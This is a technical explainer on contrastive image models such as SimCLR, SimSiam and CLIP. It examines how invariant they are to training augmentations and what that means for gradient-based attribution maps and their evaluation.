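# Augmentation invariance and attribution maps for contrastive image models

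## Contrastive training and attribution maps

Contrastive learning trains an image model without labels. A training program applies random changes, called *augmentations*, to a photograph to make two altered versions, called *views* (perhaps a tight crop and a greyscale copy). It adjusts the model until both views give nearly the same output, while the outputs for different photographs stay apart. A model is *invariant* to a change if the change does not affect its output. Engineers reuse the trained model for tasks such as classification, often with far fewer labelled pictures than they would otherwise need.

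An attribution map scores each pixel or region of an image for how much it contributed to a chosen model output. Most attribution methods were designed for image classifiers, which output a list of class scores. In *Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning*, Sammani, Joukovsky and Deligiannis (2022) argued that such methods mislead when applied to models trained for augmentation invariance, because the methods don't account for that invariance. They proposed averaging gradient maps over many strengths of an augmentation, a method they named Averaged Transforms, and expected it to produce more accurate maps.

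### One training step in SimCLR

Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced SimCLR, the simplest of the well-known contrastive methods, in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. Each training step starts with a batch of $N$ images (4,096 by default). The program creates two randomly augmented views of each image, which gives $2N$ views. Two views of the same image form a *positive pair*.

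Every view $\tilde{x}$ then passes through two networks. The *encoder* $f$, a 50-layer convolutional network of the ResNet family, turns the view into a vector $h = f(\tilde{x})$ of 2,048 numbers, the *representation*. The *projection head* $g$, a small network with one hidden layer, turns $h$ into a shorter vector of 128 numbers:

$$z = g(h) = W^{(2)}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{(1)}h)$$

Here $W^{(1)}$ and $W^{(2)}$ are matrices of learned weights, and ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The program compares two views by the cosine of the angle between their output vectors, the *similarity score*:

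$$\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j) = \frac{z_i^{\top} z_j}{\|z_i\|\,\|z_j\|}$$

The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. For a positive pair $(i,j)$ the loss, which training tries to make small, is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

The sum runs over the other $2N-1$ views in the batch. The fraction is the probability that a softmax classifier choosing among them would assign to view $j$, the correct partner. With a batch of 4,096 images, each view has one partner and 8,190 *negatives*, the views of all other images. The temperature constant $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss separates close negatives from distant ones.

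In a batch of two images, view $i$ has one partner and two negatives. Suppose its similarity to the partner is 0.9, its similarities to the negatives are 0.5 and 0.1, and $\tau = 0.5$. The exponentials are 6.05, 2.72 and 1.22, so the fraction is 0.61 and the loss is 0.50. If training raises only the partner's similarity, to 1.0, the loss falls to 0.43. If it instead lowers the closer negative's similarity from 0.5 to 0.1, the loss falls to 0.34. Only the first change increases invariance to augmentation. At $\tau = 0.1$, the original similarities already give a loss of 0.02, so a pair this well separated from its negatives contributes almost nothing more to training.

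The program averages the loss over all positive pairs, in both orders, and updates the weights of $f$ and $g$ together, without using labels. Liu (2021) points out in *Understand and Improve Contrastive Learning Methods for Visual Representation* that all other images count as negatives whatever they show, so the loss pushes apart the representations of two different beagles just as it does those of a beagle and a teapot.

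After training, SimCLR's users discard the projection head and keep the encoder. Chen and colleagues found that a linear classifier scored over 10 percentage points higher on the encoder's output $h$ than on the projection head's output $z$. Explaining "the model" is ambiguous because the loss trains $z$ to be invariant, whereas most later applications use $h$.

### Which augmentations, and how strong

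Augmentation strengths matter because they set the range of changes over which the model is trained to keep its output constant. SimCLR's defaults are fairly strong. SimSiam, a later method from Chen and He's *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (2020), uses the same kinds of augmentation with milder crops and colour changes.

| Augmentation | SimCLR | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|
| Random crop, resized to 224 × 224 pixels | 8% to 100% of the image area | 20% to 100% of the image area |
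| Horizontal flip | half of all views | yes |
| Colour jitter | 80% of views; strength 0.8 for brightness, contrast and saturation, 0.2 for hue | 80% of views; strength 0.4 for brightness, contrast and saturation, 0.1 for hue |
| Greyscale conversion | 20% of views | 20% of views |
| Gaussian blur | half of all views; standard deviation 0.1 to 2.0 | standard deviation 0.1 to 2.0 |

A contrast strength of 0.8 means the program multiplies the contrast by a random factor between 0.2 and 1.8. SimCLR skips jitter with probability 0.2 and, independently, skips greyscale conversion with probability 0.8, so only about one view in six (16%) keeps its original colours. The smallest crops change the picture even more. They cover 8% of its area, and a square crop of that size is about 28% as wide as the picture, so one view of a dog may show an ear and the other a paw.

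The colour changes stop the network from relying on colour to match crops, which could leave it learning little about shape. Crops from one photograph tend to share a colour distribution, and Chen and colleagues showed that colour histograms alone are enough to tell images apart. They trained models with increasingly strong colour changes, then fitted a linear classifier to each frozen representation. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, rose from 59.6% at one eighth of the default strength to 63.2% at full strength, and to 64.5% with blur added. The same changes lowered an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 77.0% to 75.7%, and to 75.4% with blur added. Developers of classifiers therefore have little reason to use such strong colour augmentation, and contrastive models have usually been trained with much more of it.

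### Three relatives of SimCLR

A network trained only to give equal outputs for two views of an image can trivially succeed by giving every image the same vector, which makes it perfectly invariant but useless. SimCLR's negatives prevent this by penalising a model whose outputs are all the same.

SimSiam uses no negative pairs. It passes one view through an extra small network, the predictor, and matches the result to the other view's output, which it treats as a constant when it computes the weight update. This last device, the stop-gradient, is what keeps the outputs from collapsing: when Chen and He removed it, accuracy fell from 67.7% to 0.1%, the level of guessing. (Sammani and colleagues list a momentum encoder, a slowly updated copy of the network, among SimSiam's parts, but Chen and He designed it to do without one.)

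Barlow Twins, the method of Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, also has no negative pairs in its loss. It computes the correlation $C_{ij}$, across a batch, between output number $i$ for one set of views and output number $j$ for the other set, and pushes the resulting matrix towards the identity:

$$L = \sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} C_{ij}^2$$

The first sum rewards agreement between the two views. The second, weighted by the constant $\lambda$, stops different output numbers from repeating the same information.

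MoCo v3 (Chen, Xie and He, 2021) keeps negatives and a loss of the same form as SimCLR's, but encodes the second view with a momentum encoder. *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, which introduced the method, uses it mainly to train Vision Transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and process them as a sequence.

Sammani and colleagues tested their maps on all of these methods, using the second version of SimCLR instead of the original. They note that the Barlow Twins task is not strictly contrastive, but include it because it also learns from pairs of inputs.

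### How attribution maps work

Most attribution methods start from a single number $F(x)$, the *explanation target*, which the model computes from an image $x$. For a classifier, it is usually the score of one class, such as "gazelle".

The plain gradient map is the derivative of the target with respect to each pixel value:

$$M(x) = \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x}$$

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses a linear model to motivate gradient attribution maps. If the score were $w^{\top}x + b$, the size of each weight in $w$ would show how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near a given image, and the weights of that function are the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels. One backward pass computes the whole gradient. For a colour image, the map's value at each pixel is the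 largest absolute derivative among its three colour channels.

A derivative measures sensitivity, which differs from contribution. In the linear model, pixel $i$ adds $w_i x_i$ to the score, and this suggests the product known as *Input × Gradient*:

$$x \odot \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two arrays entry by entry. The product has a side effect that Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, describe: a pixel with value zero always gets a score of zero. If zero encodes black, the map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. The multiplication also copies edges from the photograph into the map, which makes the map look sharper whether or not the network used those edges. Names vary here, and comparisons between papers go wrong easily. Sammani and colleagues call this product a saliency map, while the textbook *Introduction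 to Computer Vision* (2026) uses that name for the gradient without the multiplication.

Plain gradient maps tend to look noisy, with bright specks scattered over the picture. Smilkov and colleagues traced the derivatives of one pixel along a path so short that the images at its two ends look identical, and found that the derivatives changed a great deal on the way, although the network classified every image on the path correctly. They concluded that the gradient at a single point means less than a local average, and proposed SmoothGrad:

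$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M(x + \epsilon_k), \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Each $\epsilon_k$ is a fresh sample of Gaussian noise for all pixels. Judged by eye, a noise level of 10% to 20% of the pixel range worked best, and more than 50 samples brought little visible change. The SmoothGrad paper offers no numerical test of whether the smoother maps describe the network better. Averaged Transforms follows the same outline but uses augmentation strengths in place of noise.

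Saturation is another weakness of local derivatives. Take a target that depends on one feature $x$, rises one for one until $x = 1$, and then stays flat at 1. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so the gradient map and Input × Gradient both report that the feature contributes nothing, though without it the target would be 0. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed *Integrated Gradients* in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). The method collects derivatives along the whole straight line from a baseline image $x'$, often plain black, to the actual image:

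$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the one-feature case with baseline 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope of 0.5, times the distance of 2, gives 1, which is the difference between $F(2)$ and $F(0)$. More generally, *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) states that the scores of all pixels sum to $F(x) - F(x')$ when $F$ is differentiable everywhere. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum, which comes within 5% of the integral with 20 to 300 steps, according to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019). The same paper calls the choice of baseline an open question. The choice matters because every score is relative to the baseline. For example, a black pixel scores zero if the baseline is also black.

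*Guided Backpropagation* changes the backward pass by discarding negative signals at each ReLU unit, so the map shows only features that increase the target. The maps are very sharp, but Smilkov and colleagues found that they often failed on images with a uniform background and were worse than the other methods at separating two objects in one picture.

Grad-CAM uses a late convolutional layer, where each channel is a coarse grid of responses to some visual pattern. It weights each channel by the average gradient of the target with respect to that channel's values, sums the weighted channels, and sets negative values to zero. This produces a low-resolution heatmap that can be enlarged to the size of the image.

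*Occlusion* needs no gradients. It slides a grey or black square over the image, runs the model at each position, and records how far the target drops. Sammani and colleagues use a square 64 pixels wide that moves 8 pixels at a time, which takes 441 runs of the model for a 224 × 224 image.

### An encoder has no class score

Every formula above needs the single number $F(x)$. Simonyan and colleagues noted that they knew which output to explain because their network was trained on labels. Earlier researchers using an unsupervised network had needed a separate set of annotated images to find a neuron that responded to a given class. Even with labels, one must choose between a class's raw score and its probability. Simonyan and colleagues maximised the raw score when generating images to typify a class, because lowering the scores of other animals can also raise the probability of "gazelle".

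A contrastive encoder doesn't determine which number an attribution map should explain. Its output is a vector of 2,048 numbers, and training doesn't assign a meaning to any particular one. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values, so differentiating every output with respect to every pixel value would produce about 308 million derivatives. An attribution map therefore requires reducing the vector to one number first, and it explains only that number.

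For a pair of images the natural candidate is the similarity score, since it is the quantity that SimCLR's loss works on:

$$s(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{sim}(z_1, z_2)$$

The score depends on both images, so it has a derivative with respect to each, and two maps result. With Input × Gradient they are $x_1 \odot \partial s/\partial x_1$ and $x_2 \odot \partial s/\partial x_2$. Each belongs to the pair. If someone compares a photograph of a dog on a lawn with another dog, the map may pick out the head; if the partner is a picture of a meadow, the map for the same photograph may move to the grass. (Some later methods compare an image with a whole collection instead of a single partner.)

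Sammani and colleagues also object to such maps for a reason separate from invariance. They argue that applying a classifier method to each image in turn treats the two images as independent and misses how they interact. This overstates the problem for gradients of the similarity score, because the derivative with respect to $x_1$ already contains $z_2$, so the partner image affects the map. However, a gradient at one point doesn't show how the score would behave if the partner were a different view, which averaging over augmentations is meant to capture.

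### Insertion and deletion tests

The quality of attribution maps is hard to judge by eye, because a map can match human expectations and still misdescribe the network. Some researchers check whether a classifier's map covers the object in the picture. Sammani and colleagues don't do this for contrastive models, because a model can score two images as similar without relying on a whole object. They instead test *faithfulness*, the degree to which a map reflects what the model computes.

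The deletion test removes pixels from the full image in steps, beginning with those ranked highest in the map. After each step, the tester runs the model and records the target. If the top-ranked pixels are the ones that matter, the target falls early and the area under the curve is small. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred image and restores the top-ranked pixels first, so a good map makes the target rise early and gives a large area.

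Here is an invented case, with two maps for one image and a target that is 0.90 on the full picture.

| Share of pixels changed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, map A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Deletion, map B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Insertion, map A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Insertion, map B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.46 |

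The area is the average height of the curve. For map A under deletion, the mean heights of the four intervals are 0.65, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, which average 0.30. Map A has the best result on both tests. The calculation uses only the ranking of the pixels, so two maps that rank them in the same order get the same result, even if their scores are very different.

Deletion and insertion areas also depend on the model. Removing pixels produces images unlike any in the training set, which may partly explain a fall in the target. Insertion starts from a blurred image, and many contrastive models have learned to tolerate blur. If the blurred image already scores 0.60 instead of 0.10, even a poor map can end up with an area above 0.60. Insertion scores of 0.8 on one model and 0.7 on another are therefore weak evidence about which model has the better map. It is safer to compare maps of the same images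 on the same model.

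## How invariant contrastive models are

The case for Averaged Transforms starts from the premise that contrastive models are invariant to their training augmentations. Strictly, that would mean

$$f(t(x)) = f(x)$$

for every image $x$ and every augmentation $t$. SimCLR and its relatives don't build this equation into the network. Their losses only reward a model for coming close to it.

*Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation via a Self-Supervised Semantic Bridge* (2026) gives a short proof that a network trained with DINO would produce equal outputs for all views of an image if its loss reached the minimum. DINO trains a network to match the output of a slowly updated copy of itself. Both outputs are probability distributions, and the loss is the cross-entropy between them, which is smallest for a given target distribution when the other distribution equals it. Real training stops short of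 that minimum, and in SimCLR the pull between two views of an image weakens once the pair is well separated from its negatives.

Contrastive models are only approximately invariant, and measuring how invariant they are requires comparing the similarity between views of the same photograph with the similarity between different photographs. A similarity of 0.9 between two views of one photograph is strong evidence of invariance if different photographs average 0.1, but it means little if they average 0.85, because the model then produces similar features for most images. *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* (Ericsson and Gouk, 2021) combines the two measurements into one score, which is the cosine similarity between feature vectors after subtracting the average vector and rescaling the features to remove their correlations. Unrelated images should then score near 0, and a score of 1 means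 that the transformation didn't change the direction of the vector.

### Similarity between views

Ericsson and Gouk trained three ResNet-50 networks with MoCo-v2, the predecessor of MoCo v3. One was trained with all the usual augmentations, one with only crops and flips, and one with only colour changes and blur. They then used these networks, an untrained network and an ordinary classifier to compare 1,000 ImageNet photographs with transformed copies.

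| Transformation | Untrained | Classifier | MoCo-v2, all augmentations | MoCo-v2, crops and flips | MoCo-v2, colour and blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Hue | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.99 |
| Brightness | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Horizontal flip | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Rotation | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Blur | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
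| Resized crop | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

Standard contrastive training made the network much more tolerant of colour changes than a classifier. For hue, the contrastive network scored 0.93 and the classifier scored 0.64. The gain for greyscale is smaller than it looks because even an untrained network scored 0.81. The contrastive network was practically no more tolerant of crops and blur than the classifier, although MoCo-v2 training uses both as augmentations.

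The low scores for crops and blur partly reflect a harsh test. The test crops were 25% to 75% of the picture's width and height, or roughly 6% to 56% of its area, whereas the training crops covered 20% to 100% of the area. The test blur went up to a standard deviation of 20, ten times the training maximum. Scores within the training range would probably be higher. But the harsh test doesn't explain why the classifier does equally well, or why the network trained without crops scores 0.73 on blur while the one trained with everything scores only 0.29. Ericsson and Gouk see a trade-off in which models that gain invariance to colour and texture changes lose some invariance to spatial changes, and vice versa. They found that four other self-supervised methods (BYOL, SwAV, Barlow Twins and DINO) fell between their two specialised networks on both kinds of invariance. Many of the similarities were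 still rising when training ended after 200 passes through the data, so longer training may produce more invariance.

The invariance partly carries over to real photographs. For textures under light of different colour temperatures, MoCo-v2 with all augmentations scored 0.97 and the classifier 0.89. For objects seen from different angles, the scores were 0.77 and 0.64. On pairs of sharp and naturally blurred photographs, the two networks scored 0.90 and 0.89, but the untrained network scored 0.91, so these scores are not evidence that training made the networks invariant to blur.

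Features can have a high similarity and still retain information about what changed. Ericsson and Gouk also tried to predict the properties of rendered scenes from the features. The network trained only on colour changes and blur has a hue similarity of 0.99. From its features, they could barely recover the colour of the spotlight ($R^2 = 0.22$, where 1 is perfect), but they recovered the background colour well ($R^2 = 0.88$). A colour change can move the feature vector very little but in a consistent direction, which is enough to predict the colour.

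Rashtchian, Herrmann and colleagues (2023), in *Substance or Style*, found the same thing on a larger scale. They applied 30 transformations to ImageNet pictures and trained a *probe*, a small network that takes only the frozen features as input, to identify which transformation, if any, had been applied. The probe was right 93.05% of the time on a SimCLR encoder's features and 94.12% on a classifier's, compared with about 3% for guessing. They describe SimCLR as fairly invariant to hue, saturation and brightness, but sensitive to blur even though its training includes blur. This agrees with the MoCo-v2 scores, despite a different architecture and a much larger training set.

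### Why crop invariance cannot be exact

More training could not have raised the crop score to 1 in a useful model. If the output stays the same when a crop removes the dog and shows only the lawn, the output does not depend on the dog. Some crop removes each part of a picture, so a model whose output stayed the same under every possible crop could not use any part of the picture.

A collage makes the argument precise. Take any two images $a$ and $b$, shrink each to a quarter of its area, and paste them into one picture $c$ with two others. Cropping $c$ to the right quarter and enlarging it gives back $a$, apart from some lost resolution, and another crop gives back $b$. Both SimCLR and SimSiam allow crops of this size. Exact invariance then requires

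$$f(a) = f(c) = f(b)$$

and since $a$ and $b$ were arbitrary, the model gives every image the same output.

Training sets contain few such collages, but ordinary photographs overlap too. Wu, Zhuang and colleagues call it a *collision* when two different images yield the same view (*On Mutual Information in Contrastive Learning for Visual Representations*, 2020). For example, a dog photograph and a cow photograph may both contain a patch of plain grass. Suppose a model gives the two photographs perpendicular embeddings, with a similarity of 0. The angle between them is at most the sum of their angles to the shared patch, so at least one photograph must be 45° or more from the patch, with a similarity of at most 0.71. Training therefore has to compromise between keeping views of the same image together and keeping different images apart.

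Wu and colleagues argue that contrastive learning works because these collisions link images that share content. When they trained earlier contrastive methods with subsets of the augmentations, flips and greyscale conversion alone did no better than no augmentation. Cropping, to which a model cannot be exactly invariant, brought most of the benefit.

A network that first converts its input to greyscale is exactly invariant to greyscale conversion and can still tell dogs from teapots, but it loses colour information. Zhang and Ma (2022), in *Rethinking the Augmentation Module in Contrastive Learning*, give the example of flowers such as morning glory, which colour jitter makes harder to learn because colour helps to identify them.

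### Colour in reconstructed images

Sammani and colleagues also chose colour when they checked the premise themselves. In the appendix to their paper, they describe a *feature inversion*, a search for an image that produces a given set of features. They recorded a photograph's features at the third, fourth and fifth layers of a ResNet-50, then adjusted the pixels of a faint random-noise image over 200 steps until its features resembled the recorded ones. Penalties on abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels and on extreme pixel values steered the search towards natural-looking pictures. They ran the inversion on SimCLRv2 and on the same architecture trained as a classifier. With SimCLRv2, the reconstructed images lost colour saturation from layer to layer, and they concluded that its features are more invariant to colour than the classifier's.

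The fading shows that colour contributes little to the distance between deep feature vectors, since the search could reduce that distance without restoring the colours. The features may still contain colour information, because the search returns only one of many images that produce nearly the same features. It starts almost without colour and penalises extreme pixel values, so weakly encoded colours will tend to stay faded. The evidence is a single figure judged by eye, so it doesn't measure the size of the effect, and it doesn't apply to crops or blur.

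Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, used a method that can detect weaker signals. They trained a diffusion model, a network that generates images from noise, to take a feature vector as an extra input and generate images that match it. They then generated several images for each vector. The vector contains only the information that stays the same across those images. They also checked that the images matched their vectors. For SimCLR, the original image was almost always the nearest neighbour of the generated one (average rank 1.16, where 1 is perfect).

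They then altered a test photograph and checked whether the generated pictures changed with it. With the encoder outputs of SimCLR and DINO, a greyscale photograph led to greyscale pictures, and the object's size and the background colours also carried over. Only vertical shifts seemed to make no difference. Bordes and colleagues say it is a mistake to believe that these encoders are invariant to their training augmentations. This evidence is also visual, but it doesn't contradict the feature inversion, because the inversion shows how much colour changes the features, while the diffusion model can learn to detect even a small change.

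### Encoder and projection head

When Bordes and colleagues gave the diffusion model the projection head's output instead, its pictures varied much more. They still showed the right object size but no longer reflected the background colour or whether the photograph was grey. Much of the invariance is therefore in the projection head, which users discard.

A linear head shows how this can happen. Suppose the encoder outputs two numbers, one for shape and one for colour, and the head keeps only the first:

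$$z = Wh, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

A colour photograph with $h = (3, 2)$ and its greyscale copy with $h = (3, 0)$ both give $z = 3$. Their similarity is 0.83 before the head and 1 after it. In general, an augmentation that moves the encoder's output by $v$ leaves $z$ unchanged whenever $Wv = 0$. The loss depends only on $z$, so it never requires $v$ to be zero.

*The Geometry of Projection Heads* (Chaudhry, 2026) develops this idea for nonlinear heads. In its account, the head squeezes all views of an image towards one point. This shields the encoder, which can keep the coat colour that a later classifier of cat breeds might need. The theory relies on simplifying assumptions, including that the head adapts faster than the encoder. *Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses information theory to reach a similar view,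 that an effective head filters out whatever is irrelevant to the contrastive objective.

Chen and colleagues trained small networks to identify the transformation applied to an image and found that SimCLR's representation contains much more information about the transformation before the projection head than after it. Rashtchian and colleagues made a similar comparison, and their probe was about 15 percentage points more accurate on SimCLR's encoder output than on the projection head's output.

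The boundary is not sharp, however. In *Guillotine Regularization*, Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) rendered 3D objects under a coloured spotlight and used linear models to predict the properties of each scene from each layer of a SimCLR network. All the properties were easiest to recover before the head, but the best layer varied. It was the encoder's fourth block for the object's rotation and the third for the spotlight's hue, so some colour information had already become harder to recover within the encoder. That fits the gradual fading in the feature inversion, which looked only at encoder layers.

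*SEIS* (2026) found the same rise with depth in classification and segmentation networks, where invariance to shifts, rotations and similar geometric changes increased towards the deeper layers of the encoder. Augmentation during training raised it further, from about 0.09 to 0.18 at the narrowest point of a segmentation network. It also strengthened *equivariance* there, meaning that the features changed more predictably with the image. These networks were not contrastive, but the result is a reason not to assume that augmentation only erases information. *Post-Training Augmentation Invariance* (2025) trains additional encoders on frozen SwAV and DINO features to make them invariant to crops, among other changes. This would have little point if training with crops had already made the features invariant.

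An attribution map therefore depends on whether the similarity score is computed from $z$ or $h$. A map for $z$ may correctly give colour little weight while colour can still affect a score computed from $h$, so the two maps can differ without either being wrong.

### CLIP as a boundary case

CLIP, OpenAI's image-and-text model, is also contrastive, but its positive pair is a picture and its caption. The negatives are the captions of other pictures in the batch. The only image augmentation used in training is a random square crop of the resized picture, with no colour jitter, greyscale conversion or blur. Sammani and colleagues nevertheless cite CLIP among the contrastive models that aim to learn invariance from augmentations.

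CLIP's loss has no term that compares two views of one image, so what the model can ignore without increasing its loss depends on what captions leave out. Any invariance to crops arises indirectly, because two crops that both lie close to the same caption also lie fairly close to each other. Augmentation doesn't create even this indirect pressure to ignore colour, and a caption such as "a red bus" rewards the model for keeping it.

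In the experiment by Rashtchian and colleagues, a probe on CLIP's features identified the transformation correctly 96.45% of the time, 3.4 points more than with SimCLR. For artistic styles that the probe had not seen in training, it recognised a style change 86% of the time with CLIP and 54% with SimCLR. Captions often mention that a picture is a sketch or a painting, which may explain this larger gap, but the two models also differ in architecture and training data. A contrastive loss alone is not enough reason to assume that CLIP is invariant to colour, and averaging CLIP's gradients over colour-jitter strengths would not reflect anything in its training.

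## What invariance does to a gradient

Sammani and colleagues object that standard attribution methods fail to account for invariance. This objection only partly applies to gradient maps, because exact invariance in a score restricts the form of its gradient, whether or not the method was designed with invariance in mind. The restriction holds only loosely in trained networks, because a score that barely changes over a range of augmentations can still have steep local slopes.

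### Directions that leave the score unchanged

Let $T_\theta$ be a transformation whose strength $\theta$ varies smoothly, with $T_0$ leaving the image as it is. If the target $F$ keeps its value for all small $\theta$, then $F(T_\theta(x)) = F(x)$. Differentiating both sides at $\theta = 0$ gives

$$\nabla F(x) \cdot v(x) = 0, \qquad v(x) = \left.\frac{dT_\theta(x)}{d\theta}\right|_{\theta=0}$$

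The vector $v(x)$ is the direction in which the pixel values start to change as the transformation is applied. The gradient is orthogonal to $v(x)$. This derivation requires only that the score be differentiable.

Brightness jitter usually multiplies all pixel values by one factor, so $T_\theta(x) = (1+\theta)x$ and $v(x) = x$. The condition becomes

$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} = 0$$

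The terms of this sum are the scores of an Input × Gradient map. In a linear model without a constant term, those scores add up to the target, which is why they are usually read as contributions. Under brightness invariance they add up to zero, whether the similarity of the two images is 0.2 or 0.95, so they can't be shares of the similarity. If any score is positive, at least one other score in the image must be negative.

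Contrast jitter gives a second condition. It moves each pixel value towards or away from the image's average brightness $m$, so $v(x) = x - m$. If the score is invariant to both brightness and contrast, subtracting one condition from the other leaves $m \sum_i \partial F/\partial x_i = 0$. The plain gradient therefore also sums to zero, unless the image is black.

The derivation doesn't cover pixels whose values jitter cuts off at white. Many models also take pixel values with an average colour already subtracted. The gradient is still orthogonal to the direction of a brightness change, but that direction is no longer the input itself, so the Input × Gradient scores need not sum to zero.

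The condition barely constrains where an attribution map has high values. Brightness invariance rules out only one direction for the gradient, out of the 150,528 dimensions of a 224 × 224 colour image. Invariance to horizontal flips doesn't rule out any direction, because a flip can't be made arbitrarily small.

### Colour under greyscale invariance

Greyscale conversion restricts the gradient much more. It replaces the red, green and blue values of pixel $p$ with a weighted average, the luminance, for which image software commonly uses

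$$L_p = 0.299\,R_p + 0.587\,G_p + 0.114\,B_p$$

If every image has the same score before and after conversion, the score depends on the image only through its luminances. By the chain rule,

$$\left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial R_p}, \frac{\partial F}{\partial G_p}, \frac{\partial F}{\partial B_p}\right) = \frac{\partial F}{\partial L_p}\,(0.299,\ 0.587,\ 0.114)$$

The gradient at every pixel is a multiple of the same three weights, whether the pixel shows a red car or a blue sky. This constraint, which is also derived, removes two of the three colour directions at each pixel, or 100,352 of the 150,528 dimensions.

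*Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2023) defines model invariance for transformations that can be undone, such as shifting an image. The definition doesn't cover greyscale conversion, which can't be undone because it turns many differently coloured images into the same grey one. Invariance to greyscale conversion is such a strong restriction because the score has to be equal on all of those images.

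An exactly greyscale-invariant score has the same gradient for a photograph and its grey copy. The map of Simonyan and colleagues, which keeps the largest absolute derivative among the three channels, always keeps the green derivative. Input × Gradient, summed over the channels, gives $L_p\,\partial F/\partial L_p$ for both pictures. The channels differ only when displayed separately. A pure red pixel then has its whole score in the red channel because the gradient is multiplied by the photograph, which is not evidence that the model uses red.

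The gradient of such a model is accurate in giving colour no separate credit. If the model gives the same output for a red flower and a grey one of equal luminance, an explanation that credited the redness would be wrong.

One could measure how closely a trained network follows this result by calculating the share of the gradient's squared length that lies along the luminance weights. The share is 1 under exact invariance and about one third for a gradient with no preferred colour direction. The high greyscale similarity that Ericsson and Gouk measured for MoCo-v2 doesn't determine this share, because it compares feature vectors at two points without measuring the slopes between them.

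### Why a good match has a small gradient

The next result follows from the cosine similarity and holds for any encoder, invariant or not. Let $u(x) = z/\|z\|$ be the output vector $z$ for image $x$, rescaled to length 1. The similarity to image $y$ is then $s = u(x)^{\top}u(y)$. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of $u(x)$ with respect to the pixels of $x$. By the chain rule, the gradient of $s$ with respect to those pixels is $J^{\top}u(y)$.

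Since $u(x)$ always has length 1, a small change of the image can rotate it but can't lengthen it. Differentiating $u(x)^{\top}u(x) = 1$ gives $J^{\top}u(x) = 0$, so subtracting any multiple of $u(x)$ from $u(y)$ leaves the gradient unchanged:

$$\nabla_x s = J^{\top}\big(u(y) - s\,u(x)\big)$$

The squared length of the bracket is $1 - 2s^2 + s^2 = 1 - s^2$, and therefore

$$\|\nabla_x s\| \le \|J\|\sqrt{1-s^2}$$

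where $\|J\|$ is the largest factor by which $J$ can stretch a vector. For a given image $x$, $J$ is the same whatever the partner, so the bound depends on the partner only through $s$. The factor $\sqrt{1-s^2}$ is 0.71 at $s = 0.70$, 0.44 at 0.90 and 0.14 at 0.99. At $s = 1$ it is zero.

A pair of images with the maximum similarity score has a blank gradient map, however much the two images have in common, because no small change can raise the score of a smooth function at its maximum. An exactly invariant encoder would therefore produce a blank map for every positive pair. Training for invariance pushes positive pairs towards this maximum, where little gradient remains. By contrast, the two pairs of tiger and cat pictures that Sammani and colleagues discuss have similarities of 0.70 and 0.71, so most of the possible gradient remains.

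The bracket also limits what the remaining gradient describes to the part of the partner's vector that is perpendicular to the image's own vector, $u(x)$. The part along $u(x)$, which the two vectors share, drops out, so the map marks pixels whose change would make the first image more like the second in the ways they still differ.

Published versions of this result come mostly from research on training. Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, state it for the embedding $z$ and credit it to earlier work. If $\phi$ is the angle between the two embeddings, the gradient with respect to $z$ has length

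$$\frac{\sin\phi}{\|z\|}$$

and $\sin\phi$ equals $\sqrt{1-s^2}$. Passing from the embedding to the pixels takes only one more application of the chain rule. Draganov and colleagues use the formula to explain slow training. For two embeddings of equal length, they prove that the gain in similarity from one training step has an upper limit proportional to $\sin^2\phi$, a factor of only 0.02 at a similarity of 0.99. *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020) makes the same point for its own loss, in which nearly matched positive pairs contribute little to the gradient and poorly matched ones contribute a lot. It attributes this to the rescaling of the output vectors to length 1. *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (2026) draws the contrast with the dot product, whose gradient can change an embedding's length as well as its direction.

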